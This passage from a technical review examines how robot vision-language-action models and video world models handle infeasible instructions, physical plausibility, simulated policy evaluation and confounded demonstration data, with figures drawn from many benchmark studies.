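| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal part, ten tasks share the same scene, so a model needs the instruction to know which one to do. Without the instruction, it succeeds about as often as if it had picked a task at random.

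A model that ignored the instructions would do equally well whether they were valid or invalid. None of the eight VLAs in ConflictVLA-Bench did, so the instructions had some influence on all of them. But π0.5 came close when instructions contradicted themselves, completing the original goal in 93.8% of runs, compared with 95.0% when instructions were valid. Separate results for the Goal part would be useful, because a model can't do well there without using the instruction.

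Another result points to the wording. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, gave VLAs instructions such as to put any food except the chips on the plate. All the instructions were feasible and the robots had the necessary skills, but π0.5 followed only 2.60% of them, far fewer than if it had picked at random from two or three foods. It seems to have reached for the object it was told to leave, much as Gemma 2 9B preferred the related word in impossible sentences. Li and colleagues raised the success rate to 88.45% by adding small layers that change how the model processes the instruction and training only those layers, without any new robot recordings.

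Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, adds a training term that favours actions from which one could infer the instruction. It raised success on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%, and on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, from 55.2% to 66.5%. A model that follows instructions more closely would probably complete the original goal less often in ConflictVLA-Bench. It might then try to put the stove in the pot, since neither method teaches it that this is impossible.

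### Teaching a robot to refuse

If a VLA has no way to refuse, developers can add one and train the model to use it. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on pairs of instructions, one valid and the other with a false premise. The model learns to output text that identifies the false premise and suggests an alternative. They report that this improved the detection of false premises by 58.89% over baselines and successful responses to them by 27.89%. They found no loss of performance on valid instructions in their nine simulated tasks.

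The false premises refer to objects or conditions that are absent from the scene. Developers can easily produce such examples by changing a word in a recording's instruction. The model can often check the answer in the image, so this mainly trains it to answer questions about the scene. That would help when a robot is told to move a pot that isn't there. To learn that a pot is too heavy, the model needs examples of an arm failing to lift one, or at least the pot's weight and the arm's payload limit.

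Even whether an object is present can be hard to judge when the robot has to search for it. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated buildings. An agent is told, for example, to water the plant under the window. It goes to the room and reports whether it found the object. In half the instructions, a language model has replaced the real object with a plausible one that is absent from the room.

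Su and colleagues added a "not found" option to DUET, an existing navigation agent, and trained it by imitation on example searches. They warn that this training encourages the agent to give up too early. There are many sensible ways to search a room, and the examples don't clearly show when a search is complete, so an agent can learn that searches often end in "not found" without learning how much of the room it must see first.

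In buildings it had not seen, DUET reached the right room in 53.8% of attempts, and in 33.8% of attempts it both reached the room and answered correctly. Once in the room, it was therefore right about 63% of the time, not far above the roughly 50% it could get by always giving the same answer. ROAM, Su and colleagues' own system, uses a separate language model to search the room. It saw about 82% of the objects there, compared with DUET's 69.5%, and its best version was right in about 66% of the cases where it reached the room. Searching more thoroughly seems to help only a little if the model still has trouble recognising the object.

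Su and colleagues also analysed cases in which ROAM wrongly reported an object as not found. In 55.7% of them, the agent had failed to reach the right room and reported its own navigation failure as an infeasible instruction. A robot arm could make the same mistake by reporting that a pot is too heavy after a bad grasp.

Training on equal numbers of valid and invalid instructions creates a further risk. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven trials. Suppose a short search that finds nothing is three times as likely when the object is absent as when it is present. With half the instructions invalid, the object is absent in 75% of such cases, and "not found" is a good answer. If only one instruction in seven is invalid, the probability is

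$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{1}{7}}{3 \times \tfrac{1}{7} + \tfrac{6}{7}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and an agent that still gives up at this point is wrong two times out of three. For a reward, this means that the threshold for refusing has to fit the requests the robot will actually get. If the reward pays for every correct refusal and charges little for a wrong one, the policy can do well by refusing often.

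### Being able to act and being able to say

OpenVLA-OFT completes nearly all the valid LIBERO tasks, but it has no output that indicates which tasks it would fail. A VLM may correctly reject a 9.5 kg pot as too heavy when the prompt gives the pot's weight and the arm's payload, even if it cannot move the arm.

One can estimate how likely a policy is to complete a task by running it and counting the successes. If it fails 20 times out of 20, its chance of success is probably below 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. But that estimate applies only to this policy, and the robot has to make the 20 attempts first. To judge before acting, the model needs an additional output trained on attempts with known results, or a separate check like the one PhysReflect-VLA adds.

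The arm's failed lifts would be useful examples for such training. When the policy closes the gripper on the full stockpot and pulls, the pot does not move, and the motors may reach their torque limits. A recording of this contains the information missing from the photograph. Imitation training cannot make good use of the recording, because a policy that copied it would learn to pull at pots it cannot lift.

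## Models that predict video

A model that predicts what happens next can learn from a recording of a failed lift because it has to predict the result, while a policy that imitates would copy the failed action. But recordings of robots are scarce, so developers usually start with ordinary video, which mostly shows people and doesn't record the forces behind their movements.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

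Meta trains its V-JEPA models (the first dates from 2024) by hiding part of a video and having the model predict a learned summary of the hidden part. The summary is a set of vectors, or latents. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, write the training objective as

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\big\|\, g_\phi(f_\theta(x), \delta_y) - \operatorname{sg}\big(\bar f_\theta(y)\big) \big\|_1$$

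Here $x$ is the visible part of the video and $y$ is the hidden part. The encoder $f_\theta$ turns $x$ into latents, and the predictor $g_\phi$ uses these latents and the position $\delta_y$ of the hidden part to predict the latents of $y$. The target encoder $\bar f_\theta$, a slowly updated copy of $f_\theta$, produces the target latents for this prediction. The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences.

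The "sg" (stop-gradient) prevents training from adjusting the target to make it easier to predict. Otherwise both encoders could output the same vector for every video, and the predictor would always be right without learning anything.

A model that predicts pixels has to predict every wisp of steam above a pot. Latent representations can leave out such details and keep what is predictable, such as the pot's position and motion.

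Once trained, the model can score a new clip. It receives the first frames and predicts the latents of the later ones, and a program measures how far the prediction is from the latents of what the clip really shows:

$$S = \big\|\, g_\phi(f_\theta(\text{past}), \delta) - \bar f_\theta(\text{future}) \big\|_1$$

Researchers call $S$ "surprise", a name taken from experiments in which infants look longer at impossible events. $S$ should be high if a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops.

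Surprise measures how unexpected a clip is given the training videos, so it is a plausibility score for video. Suppose one clip shows a Franka arm lifting a covered 9.5 kg stockpot, and another shows the arm pulling on the pot without moving it. Only the second is physically possible. But pots in videos usually rise when someone pulls on them, so the impossible clip could well get the lower surprise score.

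### Results on physics benchmarks

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) measured models' surprise on three benchmarks of paired clips. The clips in each pair are alike except that one breaks a physical rule, and a model is right if its surprise is higher for that clip. Guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

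VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did the VLMs Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but on a different test, which asked them to say which clip was impossible. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is closer but still imperfect, because the two models were trained on different videos.

Li and colleagues found that models could also distinguish possible from impossible events when their targets came from a fixed encoder trained to reconstruct pixels. Predicting latents seems to be what matters, regardless of how the target encoder was trained.

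The averages hide large differences between physical properties. Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with twenty untrained networks:

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | objects continue to exist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | objects move along continuous paths | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
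| GRASP | unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | objects continue to exist when hidden | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| GRASP | solidity, collision, constant colour | no significant gain | – |
| InfLevel | objects continue to exist when hidden | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| InfLevel | gravity, solidity | no significant gain | – |

The result on support is encouraging for robot tasks such as putting a pot on a shelf. But manipulation depends on contact between solid objects, and V-JEPA showed no clear gain on solidity or collision. Garrido and colleagues suspect the model receives too few frames per second to follow such events.

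They also chose, for each property and model, the number of past frames that gave the best score. This treats all the models alike, but it requires knowing the right answers. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all 2,048 GRASP pairs, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%. A copy trained further on video scored 55.6%, and one also trained on physical time series scored 57.8%. The studies may differ in other ways, but a model judging a robot's actions would have to use a fixed setting, so *Time-JEPA*'s lower scores are probably more relevant.

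IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark from 2025, has 1,416 photorealistic clips. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports accuracy of 96.4% for people and between 50% and 54% for four video models. V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, while an older V-JEPA trained on less than 0.01% as much video scored 54%. More video of the same kind therefore does not seem to solve the problem.

VLMs did no better. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) found that the largest open models it tested scored at most 52% on IntPhys 2. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones are much better at spotting physical errors in robot videos, as the RoboProbe results below show.

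Latents can contain the information even when the surprise score is low. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort IntPhys 2 clips using their V-JEPA 2 latents. On scenes it had not seen, it was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% when it used latents from a pixel-predicting model.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used a more powerful classifier that can weigh the frames against each other. The classifier scored 78.4% with V-JEPA 2 and 23.5 points less when the frames were shuffled, so it used the order of events. But it scored nearly as well, 76.5%, with VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. All the percentages are multiples of 1/51, so the two models' scores probably differ by a single test item.

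A classifier trained on V-JEPA's latents would judge physical feasibility better than the model's surprise used directly, just as a classifier trained on a language model's activations does better than the model's sentence probabilities.

### Judging one clip at a time

A judge of robot behaviour normally sees one clip, with no matching clip for comparison. It therefore needs a single threshold that works in every scene, above which surprise counts as a sign of something impossible.

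Hristov and colleagues tested this with a simple simulated scene. A sphere drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Of the four combinations, only stopping on the platform and falling through the opening are physically possible.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere falls further |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher surprise | impossible, lower surprise |
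| Opening | impossible, higher surprise | possible, lower surprise |

V-JEPA 2's average surprise score was higher for the stopping sphere in both settings, so the score followed the sphere's movement regardless of whether anything held it up. Testing only the setting with the opening would have made the model appear to understand support.

With a threshold fitted on separate scenes, the accuracies on possible and impossible clips averaged 53.9%. The average was 80.7% in scenes with the opening and 27.1% in scenes with the platform. The threshold flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the sphere correctly came to rest on the platform. This is discouraging for robots that place objects on shelves, though the result comes from one family of synthetic scenes.

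Other changes to the clips also affected the surprise score in ways unrelated to physical possibility. Replacing a clip with copies of a single frame usually raised the score, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

The same study tested three small action-conditioned models, which predict the next latents from an image and an action. Giving them the wrong action raised their error, so they use the action, but colour changes raised it too. For DINO-WM, one of the models, the wrong action raised the error by 0.003, while a colour change that altered the pixels about as much as a change of action raised it by 0.050.

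### Choosing actions by their predicted results

Action-conditioned models can also compare actions before the robot tries any of them. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran and colleagues (2025) introduced in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public dataset of people steering Franka arms. The predictor learned to forecast the next latents from the current ones, the arm's pose and the command.

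To carry out a task, the system works as follows:

1. It encodes a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its target position, into latents $z_g$.
2. It encodes the current camera image into latents $z_0$.
3. It samples many candidate sequences of movements and predicts the latents that each would lead to.
4. It measures how far each prediction is from $z_g$, samples new candidates near the best ones, and repeats this several times.
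5. The arm carries out the first movement of the best sequence, and the system starts again from a new camera image.

In symbols, the planner looks for

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \big\| P(z_0, r_0, a_{1:H}) - z_g \big\|_1$$

where $r_0$ is the arm's current pose, $H$ is the number of movements it plans ahead, and $P$ is the predictor applied $H$ times.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms reached a target position in every attempt. With objects, the average success rates were:

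| Task | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up and place | 80% | 65% |

The researchers also supplied photographs of intermediate goals for the pick-and-place tasks, which may be why the success rates are higher than for grasping alone. Planning took about 16 seconds per movement, compared with about four minutes for a planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video.

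These are good results for so little robot data. They show that predictions learned mostly from passive video can be accurate enough to guide an arm towards light objects. But the planner only ranks candidate actions, so it always returns the best one, even if none of them can reach the goal.

Suppose the goal photograph shows the stockpot on the shelf, and the pot is on the stove, covered and full. If the predictor has learned that objects rise with the gripper, lifting will have the smallest predicted distance from the goal. When the arm pulls and the pot doesn't move, the new camera image looks almost the same as the last one, so the planner will probably choose to lift again.

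The smallest distance could in principle serve as a feasibility score, since a large value suggests that no action leads to the goal. Like surprise, though, it would need a threshold that works across scenes. It would also be wrong for the full pot, because the predicted distance is small.

### Testing a policy inside a generated world

Some world models generate video that a robot policy can act in. The policy receives an image and outputs a short series of movements. The model then generates the frames that should follow, which become the policy's next input. At the end, a person or a judge decides whether the rollout succeeded.

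In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain that this is attractive because tests on real robots require hardware and labour, while conventional simulators rely on simplified physics that represents soft objects such as cloth poorly. They also warn that video models generate physically impossible events, in which objects appear, vanish or deform.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes one of the largest checks of a video model's predictions against real robot trials. The team adapted Google's video generator Veo to follow robot commands and keep several camera views consistent. They could also edit the starting images to add new objects or backgrounds, and look for unsafe behaviour without risking an accident. They compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of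 a policy on five two-armed tasks, and report that the simulator accurately predicted the versions' relative performance.

This is useful for choosing between policies. For rewarding individual rollouts, the simulator also needs outcome preservation, which means that a generated run succeeds or fails as the real one would. If $Y$ is the real outcome of a run (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $\hat Y$ the outcome in the generated version, one can measure it as

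$$\mathrm{OP} = \Pr(\hat Y = Y)$$

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still do badly on this measure. Suppose policy A really succeeds in 60% of runs and policy B in 40%, while in the generated world they succeed in 90% and 70%. The ranking is right, but at least 30% of each policy's runs must have the wrong outcome, since

$$\mathrm{OP} \le 1 - \big|\Pr(\hat Y = 1) - \Pr(Y = 1)\big|$$

Even equal success rates would not be enough, because the simulator could get the right number of successes in the wrong runs.

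*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a new policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the simulator. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues distinguish simulators good enough for ranking policies from those safe to optimise a policy against.

### How well generated runs preserve outcomes

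*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator designed to preserve outcomes. It generates views from a head camera and two wrist cameras, predicts the arms' joint angles, and includes a judge that scores every generated frame. People marked the moment of success in the training recordings. Frames from that moment on count as successes, and all other frames, including those from failed attempts, count as failures. The developers decided against having the judge estimate progress, because real robots often slip, retry and temporarily move away from the goal.

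The researchers recorded 20 episodes of the policy π0.5 on each of six tasks with a real robot, including pouring water, folding towels and pulling out a plug. They then ran the same policy in the simulator and report that the results agreed with the real robot's, both in overall success rates and in individual episodes.

Agreement between individual episodes is the right thing to measure, but randomness in the policy limits how high it can be. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, two real runs would agree only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Replaying the recorded movements in the simulator avoids this problem because both runs use the same actions.

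*WorldLine* (2026) tests replayed movements in this way. Each simulator generates a video from a starting image and a sequence of actions, and a VLM then classifies the video as a success or a failure. The classification was correct 74% of the time for WorldLine itself, 73% for GE-Sim 2.0 and 71% for the weakest of the five systems named. How good these scores are depends on how often the original runs succeeded. If 70% of them did, labelling every video a success would be correct 70% of the time.

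These figures also combine the errors of the video and the judge. With invented numbers, suppose the generated video preserves the outcome 85% of the time and the judge reads any video correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. The final verdict is right if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

A judge may also be less accurate on generated video than on recorded video, because blurred or deformed objects are harder to interpret. A judge tested only on recordings could therefore be much less reliable inside the simulator, so GE-Sim 2.0 measured its judge's accuracy separately on generated and recorded videos.

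Visual quality is a poor substitute for such tests. When a robot unplugs a desk lamp, success and failure may look the same except for a few centimetres of cable and whether the bulb is lit. In one published example, GE-Sim 2.0 generated video of the lamp going out, while two earlier simulators did not follow the arm's movements properly and left the lamp on.

### Invented successes

In the lamp example, the earlier simulators missed a real success. The opposite error, showing success where the real robot would fail, does more harm if the simulated result is used as a reward. A simulator trained mostly on successful demonstrations could easily make this error, because in its training videos the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes.

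There is some indirect evidence that this happens. *GE-Sim 2.0* reports that earlier simulators reproduce failures less faithfully, so it added failed attempts to its training data. But it also added much other data, and its tests of individual components cover the joint-angle predictor and the judge, so the results don't show how much the failed attempts contributed.

Video generators are more likely to show false successes when they receive a written instruction instead of robot commands, because the instruction describes the desired result. If the instruction is to put a stockpot on a shelf, the generator will tend to show the robot arm doing so, however heavy the pot is.

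*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating how often these generators show the requested action with an impossible cause. The researchers gave 13 video generators the same 300 tasks, each with a starting image and an instruction. A judge model checked every video for six kinds of physical error and for whether it followed the instruction. A video fails the contact check if, for example, an object rises while the gripper holds empty space, or if the object keeps following the gripper after release.

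If 99.0% of a generator's videos follow the instruction and only 85.1% have plausible contact, at least 13.9% must follow the instruction with impossible contact. The same subtraction for other generators gives:

| Generator | Follows the instruction | Plausible contact | Follows it with impossible contact (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 99.0% | 85.1% | 13.9% |
| MiniMax H3 | 98.6% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
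| Cosmos 3 | 88.7% | 57.9% | 30.8% |
| LTX-2.5 Distilled | 88.6% | 39.0% | 49.6% |

All 13 generators got their two lowest scores in contact and in support and motion, a category that includes errors such as hovering objects. Twelve did worse with grippers than with hands. The six best generators did worst on wrist-camera views, which many robot policies rely on.

The percentages in the table are rough because the judge makes errors. Chu and colleagues trained it on human ratings, and it matched 73.7% of the 1,400 ratings they held out for testing. It matched 69.5% for contact and 65.8% for support and motion. General VLMs did somewhat worse overall, with 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

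### Errors that people can see

Human labels give a more reliable picture. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, had two annotators check 761 videos from five generators. The videos cover 239 tasks from robot datasets, and the annotators looked for five kinds of violation. This table gives the share of each generator's videos in which they found one:

| Generator | Motion without contact | Objects appear, vanish or double | Objects pass through solids | Robot deforms | Object deforms |
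|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7% | 12.6% | 10.5% | 73.8% | 23.7% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 75.0% | 32.8% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 91.7% | 29.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8% | 30.4% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 46.7% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5% | 56.2% | 53.1% | 82.4% | 57.6% |

The first three models were built for robotics and similar uses, and they made fewer errors with objects than the two general generators. Even the best of the five showed an object moving without plausible contact in about one video in five. A policy that received credit for such a video could learn to close its gripper near an object instead of on it.

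RoboProbe's results differ considerably from WorldPhy's. In WorldPhy, contact was plausible in 57.9% of Cosmos 3's videos and 55.6% of Wan2.2 5B's, whereas RoboProbe's annotators found contact errors four times as often in Wan's videos as in Cosmos3 Nano's. Differences in tasks, model versions and definitions may explain part of this, but WorldPhy's less reliable judge probably contributes. Neither set of figures is a general error rate for a generator.

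Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker. To check contact, it detects when the object starts to move, finds the frames in which the gripper is closest, and uses a VLM to judge whether it touches the object. The score is high if no plausible contact comes before the movement.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen video with a violation gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The checker averaged an AUROC of 0.894 over the five kinds of violation, and Gemini 4 Argon, which received 16 frames from each video, averaged 0.828. On objects passing through solids, the checker reached 0.894 and Gemini 0.781. Gemini also reached 0.894 when it received frames chosen using geometric measurements, which means that much of its difficulty came from not seeing the decisive moment.

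The checker also raised false alarms on recordings of real robots, which are assumed to show nothing impossible. It flagged 17.7% of them for contact errors, while Gemini flagged 8.5%. If used as part of a reward, the checker would penalise roughly one correct run in six.

False alarms are an even bigger problem with simpler prompts. *RoboGaze* (2026) tested VLMs on 914 generated clips in which people had marked every failure, when it happened and how serious it was. When asked to look for failures, standard VLMs tended to report them everywhere, and on average correctly passed only 17% of the clips that had none. RoboGaze splits the task among several copies of a model. Some look for particular kinds of failure, and another rejects reports that the frames do not support. With this system, the share of failure-free clips correctly passed rose to 85%. When the system selected generated demonstrations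 for training robots, 80% of its choices were good, compared with 71% for the alternative.

### Videos without errors that no robot could repeat

RoboGaze states that an empty report means only that the sampled frames show no failure. The system does not check whether a robot could carry out the behaviour.

The same limit applies to WorldPhy and RoboProbe. A flawless video could show a Franka arm gripping the covered stockpot by its handles, lifting it smoothly and setting it on the shelf. The gripper would touch the pot before the pot moved, nothing would pass through anything else, and the arm would keep its shape. The video would look the same whether the pot was empty or held eight litres of soup, but the arm could do this only with the empty pot.

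Such checks can therefore rule out many generated videos, but passing them is weak evidence about hidden physical properties. A better generator makes this problem harder to notice because it removes the visible errors that would have alerted a judge, while still lacking information about hidden properties such as how full the pot is.

The checks are most useful when the robot's actions are part of the input, since one can then ask whether these actions would lead to this result. *World Action Verifier* (2026) divides this question into two parts. State plausibility asks whether the predicted next state is a likely successor of the current one. Action reachability asks whether the given action would bring the robot there. Bayes' rule shows why such a split makes sense:

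$$p(s' \mid s, a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the predicted next state. The term $p(s' \mid s)$ contains no action, so a model can learn it from ordinary video. The term $p(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$. Inferring that action is often easier than predicting the whole next image. If a generated video shows the pot rising when the command was to move the arm left, the next state is plausible but does not fit the action.

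The paper argues that a separate check is better than relying on the world model's own uncertainty, which other methods use to penalise doubtful predictions. A model's uncertainty estimates tend to be good where it has plenty of data and poor where it has little, which is where they are most needed. The paper notes that a video model may forget some general physics when developers train it further on a small set of robot recordings. A separate model of $p(s' \mid s)$ can catch the resulting errors.

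But the prediction for the full stockpot would probably pass both checks. A pot in a gripper is likely to be in the air next, and an upward pull is the action that usually connects the two states. To reject the prediction, the verifier would need either the pot's weight or a reading from the arm's motors after the pull begins. It would also need training examples that link such readings to pots that did not move.

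## Training on the results of attempted actions, including failures

Recordings rarely show a robot arm pulling on a pot that does not move, because people choose what the robot attempts and seldom choose actions they expect to fail. A model trained on ordinary recordings can learn how often an action worked when someone thought it worth trying, but judging feasibility requires estimating how often the action would work if the robot tried it whether or not anyone expected it to work.

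### Watching and trying

Suppose a kitchen has 100 covered stockpots that look exactly alike. Half are empty and half are full, and the arm can lift every empty pot but no full one. The cook filled the pots and remembers nearly all of them. She has the arm lift 45 of the empty pots and, by mistake, 5 of the full ones. The recordings show 50 lifts, and 45 of them succeed:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{lift}) = \frac{45}{50} = 0.9$$

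If the robot lifted pots regardless of what the cook knows, it would succeed half the time:

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{lift})) = \sum_w P(\text{success} \mid \text{lift}, w)\,P(w) = 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Here $w$ stands for the pot's contents. The $do$ notation, which comes from the study of causality, marks an action that someone imposes regardless of the usual reasons for taking it. The observational probability of 0.9 averages over the pots the cook chose, and the interventional probability of 0.5 averages over all the pots. The contents are a confounder because they affect both the cook's choice and the result.

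A judge trained on these recordings would score every covered pot 0.9, and more recordings from the same cook would only make it more confident in that score. It would do better if the recordings included each pot's weight, because once the weight is known, the cook's choice gives no further information about whether the lift will succeed. Another remedy is to choose by coin flip which pots the arm tries. About half the recorded lifts would then fail, which is the correct rate.

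A policy's own attempts come close to this. The policy chooses its actions from camera images and some randomness, so if the judge receives the same images, the choice gives no further information about the pot. But people still choose the tasks, and they rarely give a robot a task they think it can't do.

Even $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{lift}))$ can be lower than the feasibility $F_T$, because it covers only one way of lifting the pot, while $F_T$ is based on the best way available to the robot.

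### Models that take their own actions as evidence

The cook's hidden knowledge causes a different error when a model trained on her recordings starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the prize's location, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to choose by itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

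A robot's model could do the same with the stockpots. Before acting, it estimates a 50% chance that a covered pot is empty. Once it issues the command to lift, that command becomes part of its input. In the recordings, 90% of the pots this command was used on were empty, so the model's own decision to lift the pot makes it more confident that the pot is empty.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and they distinguish it from the ordinary misreading of confounded observations. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result, a model that treats its own action as evidence updates its belief by

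$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

while the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The extra term $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the expert's probability of choosing $a$, which is relevant only if the expert made the choice.

Failures do not necessarily correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also tested a model on a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows the best arm, picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model picks arm 3 and wins nothing. Its odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one of the other arms, then change by a factor of

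$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2$$

so losing makes the model more confident in the arm that lost. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the factor of 6 disappears and the odds fall to a third. In the three sample runs of each kind, the deluded model settled on a wrong arm twice, and the corrected model ended up on the best arm every time.

Training can prevent the delusion if an expert takes part. The model chooses an action, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, shows what they would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations cannot provide this feedback because they do not continue from the model's choice when it differs from the expert's. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem. They expected the error to be small when the observations reveal the hidden fact, as a camera image does when the pot has no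 lid.

### Early tests with language models

Three studies from 2021 and 2023 tested whether interaction improves a language model. They used simulators and models much smaller than today's, so these are early results.

*PIGLeT* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses separate networks for physics and language. A program carried out randomly chosen household tasks in THOR, a simulated home, and a network with 17 million parameters learned what actions do to objects from 280,000 of the resulting changes. The researchers then connected this network to a language model using only 500 examples described in English. Given the state of up to two objects and a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase", the combined system had to predict all of the objects' attributes after the action, including their temperature and whether they were broken.

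PIGLeT got everything right in 81.8% of the validation examples, compared with 68% for T5-11B, a text model about 100 times larger. Without its pretraining, PIGLeT got 10.4%. This drop overstates the value of interaction, since 500 training examples are very few for learning 42 attributes from scratch. The comparison with T5-11B is fairer, although T5-11B also had to learn the simulator's list of attributes from those 500 examples.

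Zellers and colleagues left 30 kinds of object out of the described examples to test transfer. On the test set, PIGLeT scored 83.8% with familiar objects and 80.2% with the omitted ones, while T5-11B's score fell by more than 18 points. Even when the language model had never read the omitted objects' names, PIGLeT scored 73.4% on them. But the simulator runs included these objects, so the result mainly shows that the system can connect a word to an object whose behaviour it has already learned, which is easier than predicting what an unfamiliar object will do.

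The most important detail for feasibility is that the training set contains only steps in which at least one object changed. If the simulated robot had pulled on a heavy pot without moving it, the training set would not include that step.

In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on experience from VirtualHome, another household simulator. Their method, E2WM, collected this experience in two ways. A search program looked for plans that achieved goals such as setting a table, earning 2 points whenever it met part of a goal and losing 0.1 at every step. Other simulated agents acted at random while the simulator tracked the objects. The researchers turned the experience from both into written exercises in planning, naming an activity, counting objects and tracing an object's path. Penalizing changes to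 the parameters that mattered most for the original training kept the models from forgetting general language.

Xiang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 64.28% over the original models on 18 tasks. Accuracy at counting objects rose from 30.41% to 67.01%, and some of the trained models beat the version of ChatGPT available at the time on many tasks. The tests included household activities that were not in the training data.

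The plans' Rouge-L score rose from 34.31 to 51.23, but Rouge-L measures how much wording a plan shares with one written by a person. A plan can score well and still contain a step the robot cannot carry out, so the measure is closer to plausibility than to feasibility. The random exploration avoids the cook's bias because no hidden knowledge guided the choices. However, the exercises built from it are about where things ended up, not which actions failed.

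*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces GLAM, in which the language model learns from the rewards for its own actions, rather than from experience that a separate program collected, as in the previous two studies. The experiments used the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text, a text version of a simple game world. The baselines included the same model before this training, an agent called DRRN, and a version of Flan-T5 without pretraining that had a new output layer for choosing actions.

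GLAM compares the same model before and after interaction, which is the right design for this question, and letting the model act produces interventional data from the start. Pretraining on text still mattered, because training failed when the experimenters kept GLAM's way of scoring actions but started from a Flan-T5 without pretraining. It makes no difference in GLAM's environment whether a pot weighs 2 kg or 10 kg, so GLAM tests whether a model can learn the rules of an environment by acting in it, not whether it can learn the limits of a body.

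### A value function learned from a robot's own runs

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 models, has used real attempts on a much larger scale. Its method RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, introduced, improves a VLA with three kinds of data: demonstrations, the robot's autonomous attempts, and attempts in which a person takes over to correct a mistake. People label each run as a success or a failure. The reward at step $t$ of a run that ends at step $T$ is

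$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the run succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the run failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

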